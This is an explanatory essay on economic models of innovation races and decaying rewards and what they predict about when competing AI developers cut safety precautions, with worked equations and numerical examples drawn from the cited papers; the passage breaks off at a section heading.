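# What innovation races for one prize and for decaying rewards predict about safety

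## What separates a race for one prize from competition for rewards that decay?

Economists who study competition between inventors mostly use one of two kinds of model. In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it gets the patent while the others get nothing. If two drug companies pursue the same molecule, for example, the one that files second has paid for its laboratory but has nothing to sell. In a quality-ladder model, there is always a further improvement to make, and each improved product earns its maker a profit until somebody brings out a better one, as when the compact disc player displaced the phonograph.

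The difference may matter for safety because inventing faster often means taking less care. A developer that could win everything on a single day might skimp on precautions at very different times from one that expects a few good months from each product.

### Two kinds of reward

A single-prize race is a contest in which the first to reach a goal takes all or most of the reward and the contest ends. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the usual definition of an R&D race: firms invest in research to be first to a discovery, and the winner gets a prize while the rest get a smaller one or none. A loser may still earn something because a patent does not generally stop imitation, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. The contest is still a race because arriving a day before a rival is worth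 far more than arriving a day after. The difference in payoff between winning and losing is the prize gap.

Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, thought models of a single race left out a basic feature of real products, which get only "a limited run at the technological frontier" before better ones arrive. In their model, every product has its own quality ladder, entrepreneurs race to bring out the next version, and each success sets off another race.

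The winner of each round collects a rent, meaning profit above what the firm would earn without its lead. Under Grossman and Helpman's pricing rule, if the newest version of a product is 25 percent better than the one below it and costs the same to make, the leader can charge almost 25 percent more than cost. It still keeps its customers because the maker of the older version cannot afford to sell below cost. That margin, about a fifth of the leader's revenue, is the rent. Two firms with equally good products would undercut each other until neither earned a rent. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, explains that a patent protects the leader from copies but not from a rival with a new patentable invention, so the leader can still lose its rent.

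Nobody knows in advance when that rival will turn up. Economists handle this with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a leader earns a constant rent $\pi$ a year, the interest rate is $r$, and the hazard rate of losing the lead is $h$, then the lead is worth

$$v = \frac{\pi}{r + h}.$$

If a lead earns a rent of $100 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, a lead that can never be lost is worth $2 billion. With a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so that the average lead lasts two years, it is worth about $182 million.

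In this calculation, the profit stays the same until it stops all at once on an unknown date. The chance that it is still coming in falls to 61 percent after one year and 37 percent after two. Other leads shrink gradually as rivals draw level. The term "decaying reward" covers both cases and means profit from a lead that shrinks over time as rivals catch up or overtake.

The formula also shows that one kind of contest can gradually become the other. As $h$ falls towards zero, the leader keeps its rent almost permanently, which is close to having won a single prize. So the two kinds differ in how long the reward lasts and in whether another contest follows, and these can vary independently.

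How a follower overtakes the leader also matters. In Grossman and Helpman's model, an outsider that succeeds leapfrogs the leader, moving straight to the top of the ladder without first drawing level. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, instead assume that a laggard must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead, which gives the leader some warning. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" a little more narrowly, for a follower that moves ahead in accumulated knowledge and so becomes the favourite. They don't count a firm that makes the discovery first by luck while still behind.

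AI developers could be racing to build one decisive system. Google co-founder Sergey Brin described the competition this way in early 2025, when he told staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot", Fortune reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as smart as humans. Or developers could be selling products that are soon overtaken. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that a leading model version's share of revenue on one large marketplace halves within twelve weeks.

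### Speed, effort and precaution

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists precautions that AI developers can take: testing a system's safety and security during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. These precautions take people and time that a developer could have used to finish sooner. They can also make a product worse, for example by lowering a self-driving car's speed, or rule out a profitable one, such as a facial recognition system.

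A developer loses more from a delay when being first is worth more. Askell and colleagues do not assume that the first-mover advantage is large. A later entrant can learn from the front-runner's research, and it knows more about the market and the regulations. If a lead is worth little, developers have little reason to hurry.

Corner-cutting means spending less time or money on precautions than the developer would choose without competition. A firm with no rivals may still do too little for safety, because some of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. Such faults endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, and a monopoly carmaker might underspend on preventing them too, but only the additional shortfall caused by competition counts as corner-cutting.

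Cutting corners also differs from changing effort, meaning the money, staff and hours that go into research. A laboratory can finish a month early by hiring a night shift, which raises effort, or by dropping its last month of testing, which cuts a corner, and the two may look alike from outside. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998 to be first to sequence the human genome, the project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and, in Doraszelski's account, dramatically stepped up its pace. That is good evidence of more effort, but not evidence about whether anyone checked the sequence less carefully. The phrase "final sprint" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean a sharp rise in either effort or skipped precautions as the end of a race nears, and only skipped precautions bear directly on safety.

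Each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be worse for every competitor than another set of choices. Suppose two developers would both prefer that each test for three months rather than one. If either could gain by shortening its own tests while the other kept to three months, three months each is not an equilibrium. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they think AI developers may face one.

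In a race that unfolds over time, a firm might announce that it will keep spending on research whatever its rivals do, hoping to scare them off. Rivals have no reason to believe this if the firm would lose money by carrying on once one of them stayed in. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such empty threats by considering only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every firm's plan is still worth following at each later point in the race.

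### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that developers racing for a single prize speed up and take reckless risks near the end, while those competing for decaying rewards cut corners in every product generation.

Intuitively, the temptation to skip another test in a single-prize race should be greatest near the end, because the loser gets almost nothing even if the finish is close. When rewards decay, no particular week is decisive. Each week of testing means one less week leading the market, for this product and again for the next, so one would expect moderate pressure that keeps recurring.

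There is also an intuitive case against both halves. A developer about to win a great prize has a lot to lose if an accident would make it lose that prize. And a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to protect its reputation, as Askell and colleagues note, which ought to make it more careful over a long run of products. They also observe that most discussion of AI races assumes a definitive endpoint, but that the pressure to hurry could be just as real in a "perpetual R&D race" to stay ahead, at least while several companies are close together and being first is worth something.

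The one-sentence version of the hypothesis combines three questions that can have different answers: when developers skip precautions, how many they skip at each step, and how much danger accumulates.

A developer that cuts testing a little on every release can skip more in total than one that sprints at the end. In a made-up case, two developers each release five systems, and without competition each would test every system for twelve weeks. The first developer tests its first four systems in full and then sprints, testing the fifth for only two weeks, so it skips ten weeks. The second tests each system for nine weeks, so it skips three weeks every time, or fifteen in all.

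Which kind of competition is more dangerous depends on what the skipped weeks of testing would have caught, as well as on the pattern of corner-cutting. Suppose each skipped week adds one percentage point to the chance that a release ends in disaster. The sprinter, who skips ten weeks at the end, then runs a 10 percent risk. The steady corner-cutter, who skips three weeks per release, runs a 3 percent risk each time, which comes to about 14 percent over five releases and 46 percent over twenty. But the early weeks of testing might find most of the serious faults and the last few hardly any. If skipping three weeks adds only 1 percentage point and skipping ten adds 30, the steady corner-cutter's risk over five releases is about 5 percent, while the sprinter's is 30 percent.

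The total risk also depends on how long each risk lasts. In the example, each release carries a one-time risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that the risk persists as long as the most advanced system is ahead of the available safety measures. A developer that stops work still runs the risk until those measures catch up, so the total grows with time as well as with the number of releases.

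### What most innovation models leave out

Most economic models of innovation contain effort but no safety choice. Doraszelski's race is typical. A firm's hazard rate of making the discovery is

$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi},$$

where $u$ is its current research effort, $z$ is the knowledge it has built up from past effort, and the Greek letters set how much each one counts. The firm chooses $u$ and pays for it. It chooses nothing else, and the discovery, when it comes, does no harm. In Grossman and Helpman's model the corresponding choice is how much labour to put into research. In the simplest race that Fudenberg and colleagues study, a firm decides only whether to stay in or drop out.

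Fudenberg and Koh point to the same gap. They review the main R&D-race models since 1979 and note that in none of them does research expose every firm to a common disaster, as it does in their own model. A smaller group of models, written with AI in mind, does let developers trade safety for speed, including the racing-to-the-precipice model of Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016).

Predicting safety from a patent-race or quality-ladder model therefore requires an extra assumption about how effort and precaution are connected. If research and testing draw on the same engineers, a burst of research near the finish leaves fewer of them to test, so a prediction of more effort also implies more corner-cutting. This doesn't follow if the firm can hire for both. A firm could even work harder on testing so it can release sooner without taking more risk.

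Fudenberg and Koh assume a connection between speed and safety. In their model, safety measures improve at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and each firm chooses only how fast to advance, so the only precaution it can take is to slow down. This assumption fits a world in which safety research happens mostly outside the competing firms, or in which more money would not speed it up. It fits less well when a developer can move its own staff from building a system to testing it.

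## Why does a race for one prize lead developers to skip precautions?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can be careful only by slowing down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older and much simpler model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses its precautions directly, and a team that takes fewer finishes sooner.

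### The precipice model

There are $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, which measures how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions at all. Capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and its score is

$$\text{score} = c - s.$$

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability $s$, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, so the losers' precautions do not affect these odds.

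In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every loser, where $e$ is called enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The number $\mu$ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If $\mu$ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so the extra point rarely changes the result. If $\mu$ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions always beats a fully careful rival.

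A team with no rivals would choose $s=1$, since it would gain nothing by finishing sooner. Any lower level is therefore corner-cutting.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth for AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium all $n$ teams choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$.

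Now let one team consider cutting its safety level by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $(1-e)s$, a difference of $es$, so the cut brings an expected gain of $\varepsilon es/\mu$. But the team might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. That costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost are equal when

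$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The chance of disaster is $1-s$.

The teams stop cutting precautions before they reach zero because winning is worth less when the race is more dangerous. As $s$ falls, the gain from another cut shrinks too, while the loss from it stays at $\varepsilon/n$.

With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone. If one team lowers its level to 0.4, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, but its chance of being first with an AI that works falls from 25 to 23.8 percent. Both teams would prefer that everyone took full precautions, which would give each a 50 percent chance of success.

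If $e$ is 0.5 instead, so that a loser gets half as much from a working AI as the winner does, the formula gives $s=1$ and the risk of disaster is zero, even though there is still only one winner and the technology is just as dangerous. But 0.5 is exactly the threshold in this example, and at $e=0.6$ the risk is already one in six.

### What the teams know about each other

The zero also depends on the teams' ignorance. If each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is

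$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk. A strong team would probably have won anyway, so for it recklessness mostly spoils a victory, while a weak team seldom wins without cutting something. In the example with two teams and $e=\mu=1$, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The better of the two has a capability of 2/3 on average, which makes the winner's average safety level 1/3 and the chance of disaster 2/3.

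If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. Call the leader's advantage in capability $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the runner-up must go slightly below $s-\Delta$. It then gets about $s-\Delta$ by winning, against $(1-e)s$ if it lets the leader win, so overtaking pays only when $es$ is greater than $\Delta$. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

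$$s_{\text{top}} = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as $e$. At $e=1$, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20 percent risk of disaster and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 percent risk. In a dead heat disaster is certain.

For two teams and $\mu=1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | $e=1$ | $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
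| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving $e$ reduces the risk in every row but removes it only when teams don't know even their own strength. Developers that can buy and test each other's products are closer to the bottom row.

Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern an information hazard, meaning that knowledge makes the outcome worse. In their model, ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge of capabilities. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on $e$ and $\mu$. At $e=1$ and $\mu=4$, for example, the risk is 8 percent with private knowledge and 23 percent with public knowledge. When teams know only their own capability, the winner can be dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner can also be dangerous if two strong teams are close in capability.

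Extra rivals usually raise the risk. With no information, at $e=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, it goes from zero with two teams to 33 percent with three and 60 percent with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At $e=0.5$ and $\mu=5$, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

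### Enmity as the prize gap

In the equations, the enmity $e$ is the prize gap, measured as a share of what a working AI is worth to the winner, and it doesn't require the teams to dislike each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give two reasons why it might be large. First, the competitors may already be enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Second, the technology may change the balance of power so much that coming second is a serious loss, which it is not when the technology is the next fighter jet.

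In this model, a huge prize is dangerous only if the losers miss out on it. If a working AI becomes ten times as valuable to the winner and the losers alike, every payoff is multiplied by ten, so no developer changes its safety level.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this to study a proposal that AI firms promise to donate a large part of any enormous future profits. Suppose that $e=1$, that the winner gives away half of its prize, and that all the firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The winner then gets 0.5 from what it keeps and 0.3 from the donation, while a loser gets only the 0.3. The gap between winning and losing is now 0.5 out of the winner's 0.8, so $e$ falls to 0.625. With two firms, public capabilities and $\mu=1$, the chance of disaster drops from 67 to 49 percent. This works only if the firms believe the winner will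 pay, and Bova and colleagues admit a firm with that much money might be able to obstruct the courts.

When rivals soon wipe out a lead, the gap between winning and losing is also small. In this model, a decaying reward would therefore mean a lower $e$ and less corner-cutting in any one contest, although there would be many more contests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) addresses the separate question of how much the contest matters compared with impatience, and tries to answer it with numbers.

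### When a lead does not guarantee victory

The highest score always wins in the precipice model, so between two level teams the smallest cut in precautions decides everything. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about two rival states, make the result a matter of probability. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

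The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if $m=1$, 73 percent if $m=10$, and 99 percent if $m=50$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the precipice model.

Luck can make even a winner-take-all race safe. If two states know they are equally capable, their equilibrium safety level is $2/(me)$, capped at 1. So at $e=1$, where the loser gets nothing, both take full precautions as long as $m$ is 2 or less. If $m=2$ and one state drops a tenth of its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent. But 10 percent of its victories now end in disaster, which leaves it slightly worse off. At $m=10$, the two states take only a fifth of full precautions and face an 80 percent chance of disaster.

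A large prize gap therefore leads developers to cut corners only if skipping tests also makes them much more likely to win. More generally, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness never reduces the risk when capabilities are unknown or private. Their result is weaker for public capabilities. The risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided entirely by luck, but in their simulations it falls slightly once $m$ passes 20.

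Luck also changes the information hazard. When capabilities become public, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drop their precautions. In an example with $e=0.9$ and $\mu=1.44$, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below about 6 and riskier above that. But the difference can be small. If the highest score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5 percent under both public and private knowledge.

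Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the idea that a competitor who wrongly thinks it is behind will race harder, but it doesn't show that American engineers tested their missiles less.

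Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, and this raises the risk. In a two-team race without information and with $\mu=1$, where the higher score always wins, giving both teams' precautions equal weight raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent at $e=1$ and from zero to 25 percent at $e=0.5$. Each team gets less of the benefit of its own care and can rely on the other's, so both take less care. This version suits AI better if the runner-up's systems are also in use, as they are when several companies sell similar products.

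### More firms, and racing at a loss

In all these versions, luck determines each team's capability, and every team has to take part. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the precipice model doesn't explain why competitors invest in the race at all.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives part of the answer by modeling firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe, which the paper calls doom, but delays AGI's arrival.

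If the industry's total resources are split among more firms, those firms put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The precipice model without information gives the same result because a firm with many rivals will probably lose anyway. Its own skipped precautions therefore seldom hurt it, while it still benefits just as much from a slightly better score.

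Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. A catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so if the others are racing, it may as well try to win.

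Some made-up figures show how this can be rational. Suppose that, if doom is avoided, AGI is worth 80 to the firm that builds it and 0 to the others. Suppose also that doom is worth $-100$ to everyone and has a 60 percent chance of happening whoever builds AGI. Building AGI then has an expected value of $0.4\times80-0.6\times100=-28$, while standing aside as a rival builds it has an expected value of $-60$. Each firm would therefore rather build AGI than let a rival build it, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. The precipice model cannot produce this result, because its worst outcome is worth 0 and some team always builds the AI.

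The argument depends on each firm's expecting the others to carry on. In the example, a firm that was sure its rivals would stop would also stop, since 0 is better than $-28$. A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works this out for two sides that each either build or pause. If winning is worth $W$ and doom costs $D$, pausing together is an equilibrium once the chance of doom is above

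$$\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Both sides building is also an equilibrium, so they can still end up racing out of mistrust. According to the post, the hard part of an agreement would be checking that the other side has stopped. Checking would presumably be even harder with a dozen firms.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a worse catastrophe makes competitors rush under a wider range of conditions. In its model, the first mover has a slim chance of survival and the follower has none, so a worse catastrophe makes holding back even less attractive. In the forum post's model, by contrast, a side that pauses is safe as long as the other side pauses too, so a worse catastrophe makes it easier to sustain a joint pause. Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race depends on which of these assumptions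 is closer to the truth.

It may be possible to slow a race that nobody can stop. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly promises to spend more on safety and go more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical market size. When there are only a few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because the firms put some of them into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. All of this assumes that firms can improve safety by putting more money and computing power into it. If safety research proceeds at its own pace, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, extra resources would only make firms faster.

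### A race without dates

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is, as Bova and colleagues put it, a static game. Every team picks its safety level once, at the same time, and the highest score wins. The lead $\Delta$ is a difference in capability, not in time. The model gives a reason why a close contest with a large prize gap is dangerous, but because teams choose only once, it cannot by itself predict that they will start careful and become reckless near the end.

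Armstrong and colleagues remark that if a race takes some time, there will be a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly, the others respond, and this continues until they reach the equilibrium. They didn't model this process, but the two-team race without information, with $e=\mu=1$, can illustrate it. If both teams start at full safety and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's latest level, the first goes down to 0.82 and the second to 0.70. The next replies are 0.62 and 0.57, on the way to 0.5. Each reply is lower than the one before by a smaller amount, so most of the decline happens early. This assumes that teams never look more than one move ahead and learn nothing about their capabilities during the race.

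With these numbers, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if the teams choose their precautions without knowing where anyone stands, and 67 percent on average if they know where everyone stands. Teams that learned their positions late, and could still change their precautions, might therefore become more reckless at that point. But a leader that discovered it was more than 0.5 ahead would take more care than before.

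Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that danger may also build up because a race becomes more decisive as it goes on. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It increased spending enormously, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

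This is weak evidence that developers become reckless near the finish. The extra spending was effort, and Teller's colleagues calculated that such a fire was improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A race with Germany can't explain those later risks. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations, $m$ stays fixed throughout the race, and they leave for future work a race in which $m$ rises.

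## Does a race for one prize end in a reckless sprint?

The precipice model cannot show a sprint because its teams choose their precautions only once. In most patent-race models, firms act over time, so these models can predict when effort will peak, but their predictions conflict.

### Races without memory

In the simplest models of patent races, a firm makes no gradual progress toward the discovery. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays once, at the start, for a fixed daily chance of success. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that firms keep paying until one of them wins.

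Suppose a firm spends $x$ a year, which gives it a hazard rate of $h(x)$. Its rivals' hazard rates add up to $a$, the prize is worth $V$, the interest rate is $r$, and entering the race costs $F$. In Lee and Wilde's model, the firm's expected profit is

$$\frac{Vh(x)-x}{a+h(x)+r}-F.$$

The top of the fraction is what the firm expects to gain per year while the race lasts, and the bottom is larger when the race is likely to end soon. The formula does not depend on how long the race has been going. A firm that has searched for three years without success faces the same choice as on its first day, so it keeps spending the same amount until somebody wins.

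In a made-up example of Lee and Wilde's model, the prize is 100 million dollars, the interest rate is 5 percent, and a firm that spends $x$ million dollars a year has a hazard rate of $0.1\sqrt{x}$. A firm with no rivals spends about 3.2 million a year. With one rival, each firm spends about 12.1 million, and with two rivals about 16.4 million. In Loury's model, extra rivals make each firm spend less, because it pays the full cost even if another firm wins the next day, whereas in Lee and Wilde's model it stops paying once a rival wins.

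If firms find the extra money by cutting back on testing, they cut back just as much on the first day as on the last. So a race for a single prize can produce the steady pressure that the hypothesis predicts for decaying rewards.

### Followers who give up

Fudenberg and colleagues objected that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. In their own model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, the time it has already spent on research. A firm doing the research alone could expect to profit, but if two firms carried on to the end, both would expect to lose money.

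In this model, a firm that enters even one day after its rival drops out. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. It would never quit after that, so the follower, still facing a loss, would have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it gives up at once, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first. The leader then has no rival to hurry it near the finish.

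A follower stays in the race if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues add a preliminary invention that a firm must make before it can work on the patentable one. A follower might make it first and could then be so far ahead that the former leader quits. A follower can also catch up before the leader responds if the leader learns about its rivals' research only after a delay. In these versions of the model, firms compete hard while they are nearly even, and the contest ends once one of them gets far enough ahead.

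Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only competitor. A rival affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. This is close to the reverse of a final sprint, because the firms compete briefly at the start and then one finishes the project at its own pace.

### Effort near the finish

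The result changes when the length of each stage depends on luck. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) studied two firms that each have to complete two stages. The leader spends more than the follower, but both spend more if the follower catches up. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) likewise found that the leader makes more effort and that effort rises as the gap narrows, although a laboratory study of the same title found only limited support for their model.

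The earlier example shows how large these effects could be. If a firm now needs two discoveries in a row, each with the same hazard rate as before, equilibrium spending is as follows.

| Position | Spending per year, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One firm alone, first stage | 1.8 |
| One firm alone, second stage | 3.2 |
| Two firms, both in the first stage | 3.1 each |
| Two firms, one stage apart | 5.5 by the leader, 1.6 by the follower |
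| Two firms, both in the second stage | 12.1 each |

Two firms that are level in the last stage spend about four times as much as they did when level at the start. This sprint happens only if the follower catches up, which it does in about 35 percent of these races. In the others, total spending rises from 6.2 million to 7.1 million a year before the leader wins.

Even a firm with no rivals speeds up in the second stage, from 1.8 million to 3.2 million. Doraszelski, following Grossman and Shapiro, calls this the pure progress effect. The firm has more to gain in the last stage because success there brings the whole prize rather than only the chance to compete for it. If a lone firm also tested less at this point, that would not be corner-cutting, because competition did not cause it. A burst of activity near the end of a project is therefore weak evidence that rivals are pushing each other.

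Doraszelski himself gets nearly the opposite result. In his model, past research keeps adding to a firm's chances, as when a laboratory has started bacterial cultures and is waiting for them to grow. A firm with more research under way needs to add less, so its spending usually falls as its knowledge grows, and the follower usually spends more than the leader. In one simulation, the leader starts with a large stock of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower wins 14 percent of the races that end almost at once but 28 percent of all races, because in longer races it has time to close part of the gap.

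Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. A firm's spending can rise at first as it gains knowledge, if each piece is worth more than the one before, but once additional knowledge starts to reduce its spending, further knowledge keeps reducing it. The discovery could come on any day, so these firms never reach a last stage in which one more success is certain to win the prize.

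### Why the last period is different

Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, models both kinds of reward, but he abandoned the paper because too many similar ones were coming out. Two players compete for a fixed number of periods, and in each period they receive a benefit that depends on who, if anyone, is ahead. After the last period they also receive a "balloon" benefit, which depends on who is ahead then. If the balloon is zero, only the benefit per period matters, and if the benefit per period is zero, the players are competing for one final prize.

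In every period, both players try hardest when they are even. When one is ahead, the leader tries harder than the follower, except in the last period, when they try equally hard.

The exception arises because players take future effort into account. A follower that catches up in an early period gains a better position but then faces the harder competition that comes with being even. A leader that stays ahead keeps its position and avoids that competition, so it has more reason than the follower to make an effort. In the last period, there is no later competition to avoid, and both players care only about the difference between a lead and a tie, which is worth the same to each. A follower that held back earlier to avoid a long struggle therefore no longer has that reason to hold back.

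Rasmusen compares the players within each period, but the model can also show how effort changes from one period to the next. Suppose a player's chance of gaining a step is $0.25+0.02(\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{y})$, where $x$ is its own effort and $y$ its rival's, and future benefits count as much as present ones. First let the only reward be a final prize worth 100 to the player who is ahead, 0 to the player who is behind, and 50 to each if they tie. Tied players then put in 0.32, 0.56 and 1.00 units of effort in the last three periods. Effort rises because a player may later lose a step it gains early but keeps one it gains at the end.

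If the players instead receive those amounts in every period, and there is no final prize, effort falls toward the end rather than rising. Tied players put in 5.3, 3.1 and 1.0 units in the three periods before the last, and nothing in the last one, because a lead gained late has little time left to bring rewards. This supports half of the hypothesis, since the final prize does produce a sprint in effort. But the contrast depends on everyone knowing which period is the last. With rewards in every period and no known end, players would have no reason to ease off at a particular time.

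### Gambling when behind

A competitor can also choose how much its research results depend on luck. Economists call this a choice of variance, which measures how widely the possible results spread around their average. For example, a firm might improve a proven method a little each month, or bet everything on a new one that will either put it far ahead or fail.

In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003), the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one under certain conditions. A losing football team has the same reason to try a desperate pass, since losing by more is no worse. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) found that a laggard may even choose a less promising line of research just because the leader is not following it. If both used the same method, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard would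 stay behind.

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, reach a similar result for two players who receive a payoff at every moment, depending on how far ahead they are. Even without a single prize at stake, patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and avoid them when they are far enough ahead. Under one further condition, both take risks while the contest is close, and a dominant player soon emerges.

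*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) adds the option of quitting. Two competitors pay a constant cost while they stay in the race. Only the leader can win, and its chance of winning at each moment is constant while the race lasts. The follower stays only to gamble on taking the lead, since safe progress would never close the gap. It gambles however poor the odds are, until it falls so far behind that it drops out.

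Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying in costs 10 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.5 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. Suppose also that gambling brings the same average progress as playing safe, but the standard deviation of that progress over a year equals one year's progress. Liu's equations then imply that the follower quits when it is about 1.6 years behind. With a prize of 1,000, it quits when it is 3.7 years behind. If the prize is 100 but the standard deviation is a tenth as large, it quits when it is about eight weeks behind. As the standard deviation approaches zero, even the smallest lead makes the follower quit, as in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

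In Liu's model, the leader avoids a gamble that is worse on average than safe research. If the gamble is slightly better on average, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky result would then end the competition and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead. So the leader takes more risk as the end of the rivalry approaches, which may be long before the end of the project. The hazard rate of discovery never rises, so nobody can tell when the discovery is near.

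These gambles are not necessarily dangerous. A company that tries an unusual design may lose only its own money, and a cautious laboratory can run experiments whose results are very uncertain. The models bear on safety when the gamble is to release something before anyone has tested it properly. A failure may then hurt the rival too, so even a desperate follower has more to lose.

### When a gamble endangers everyone

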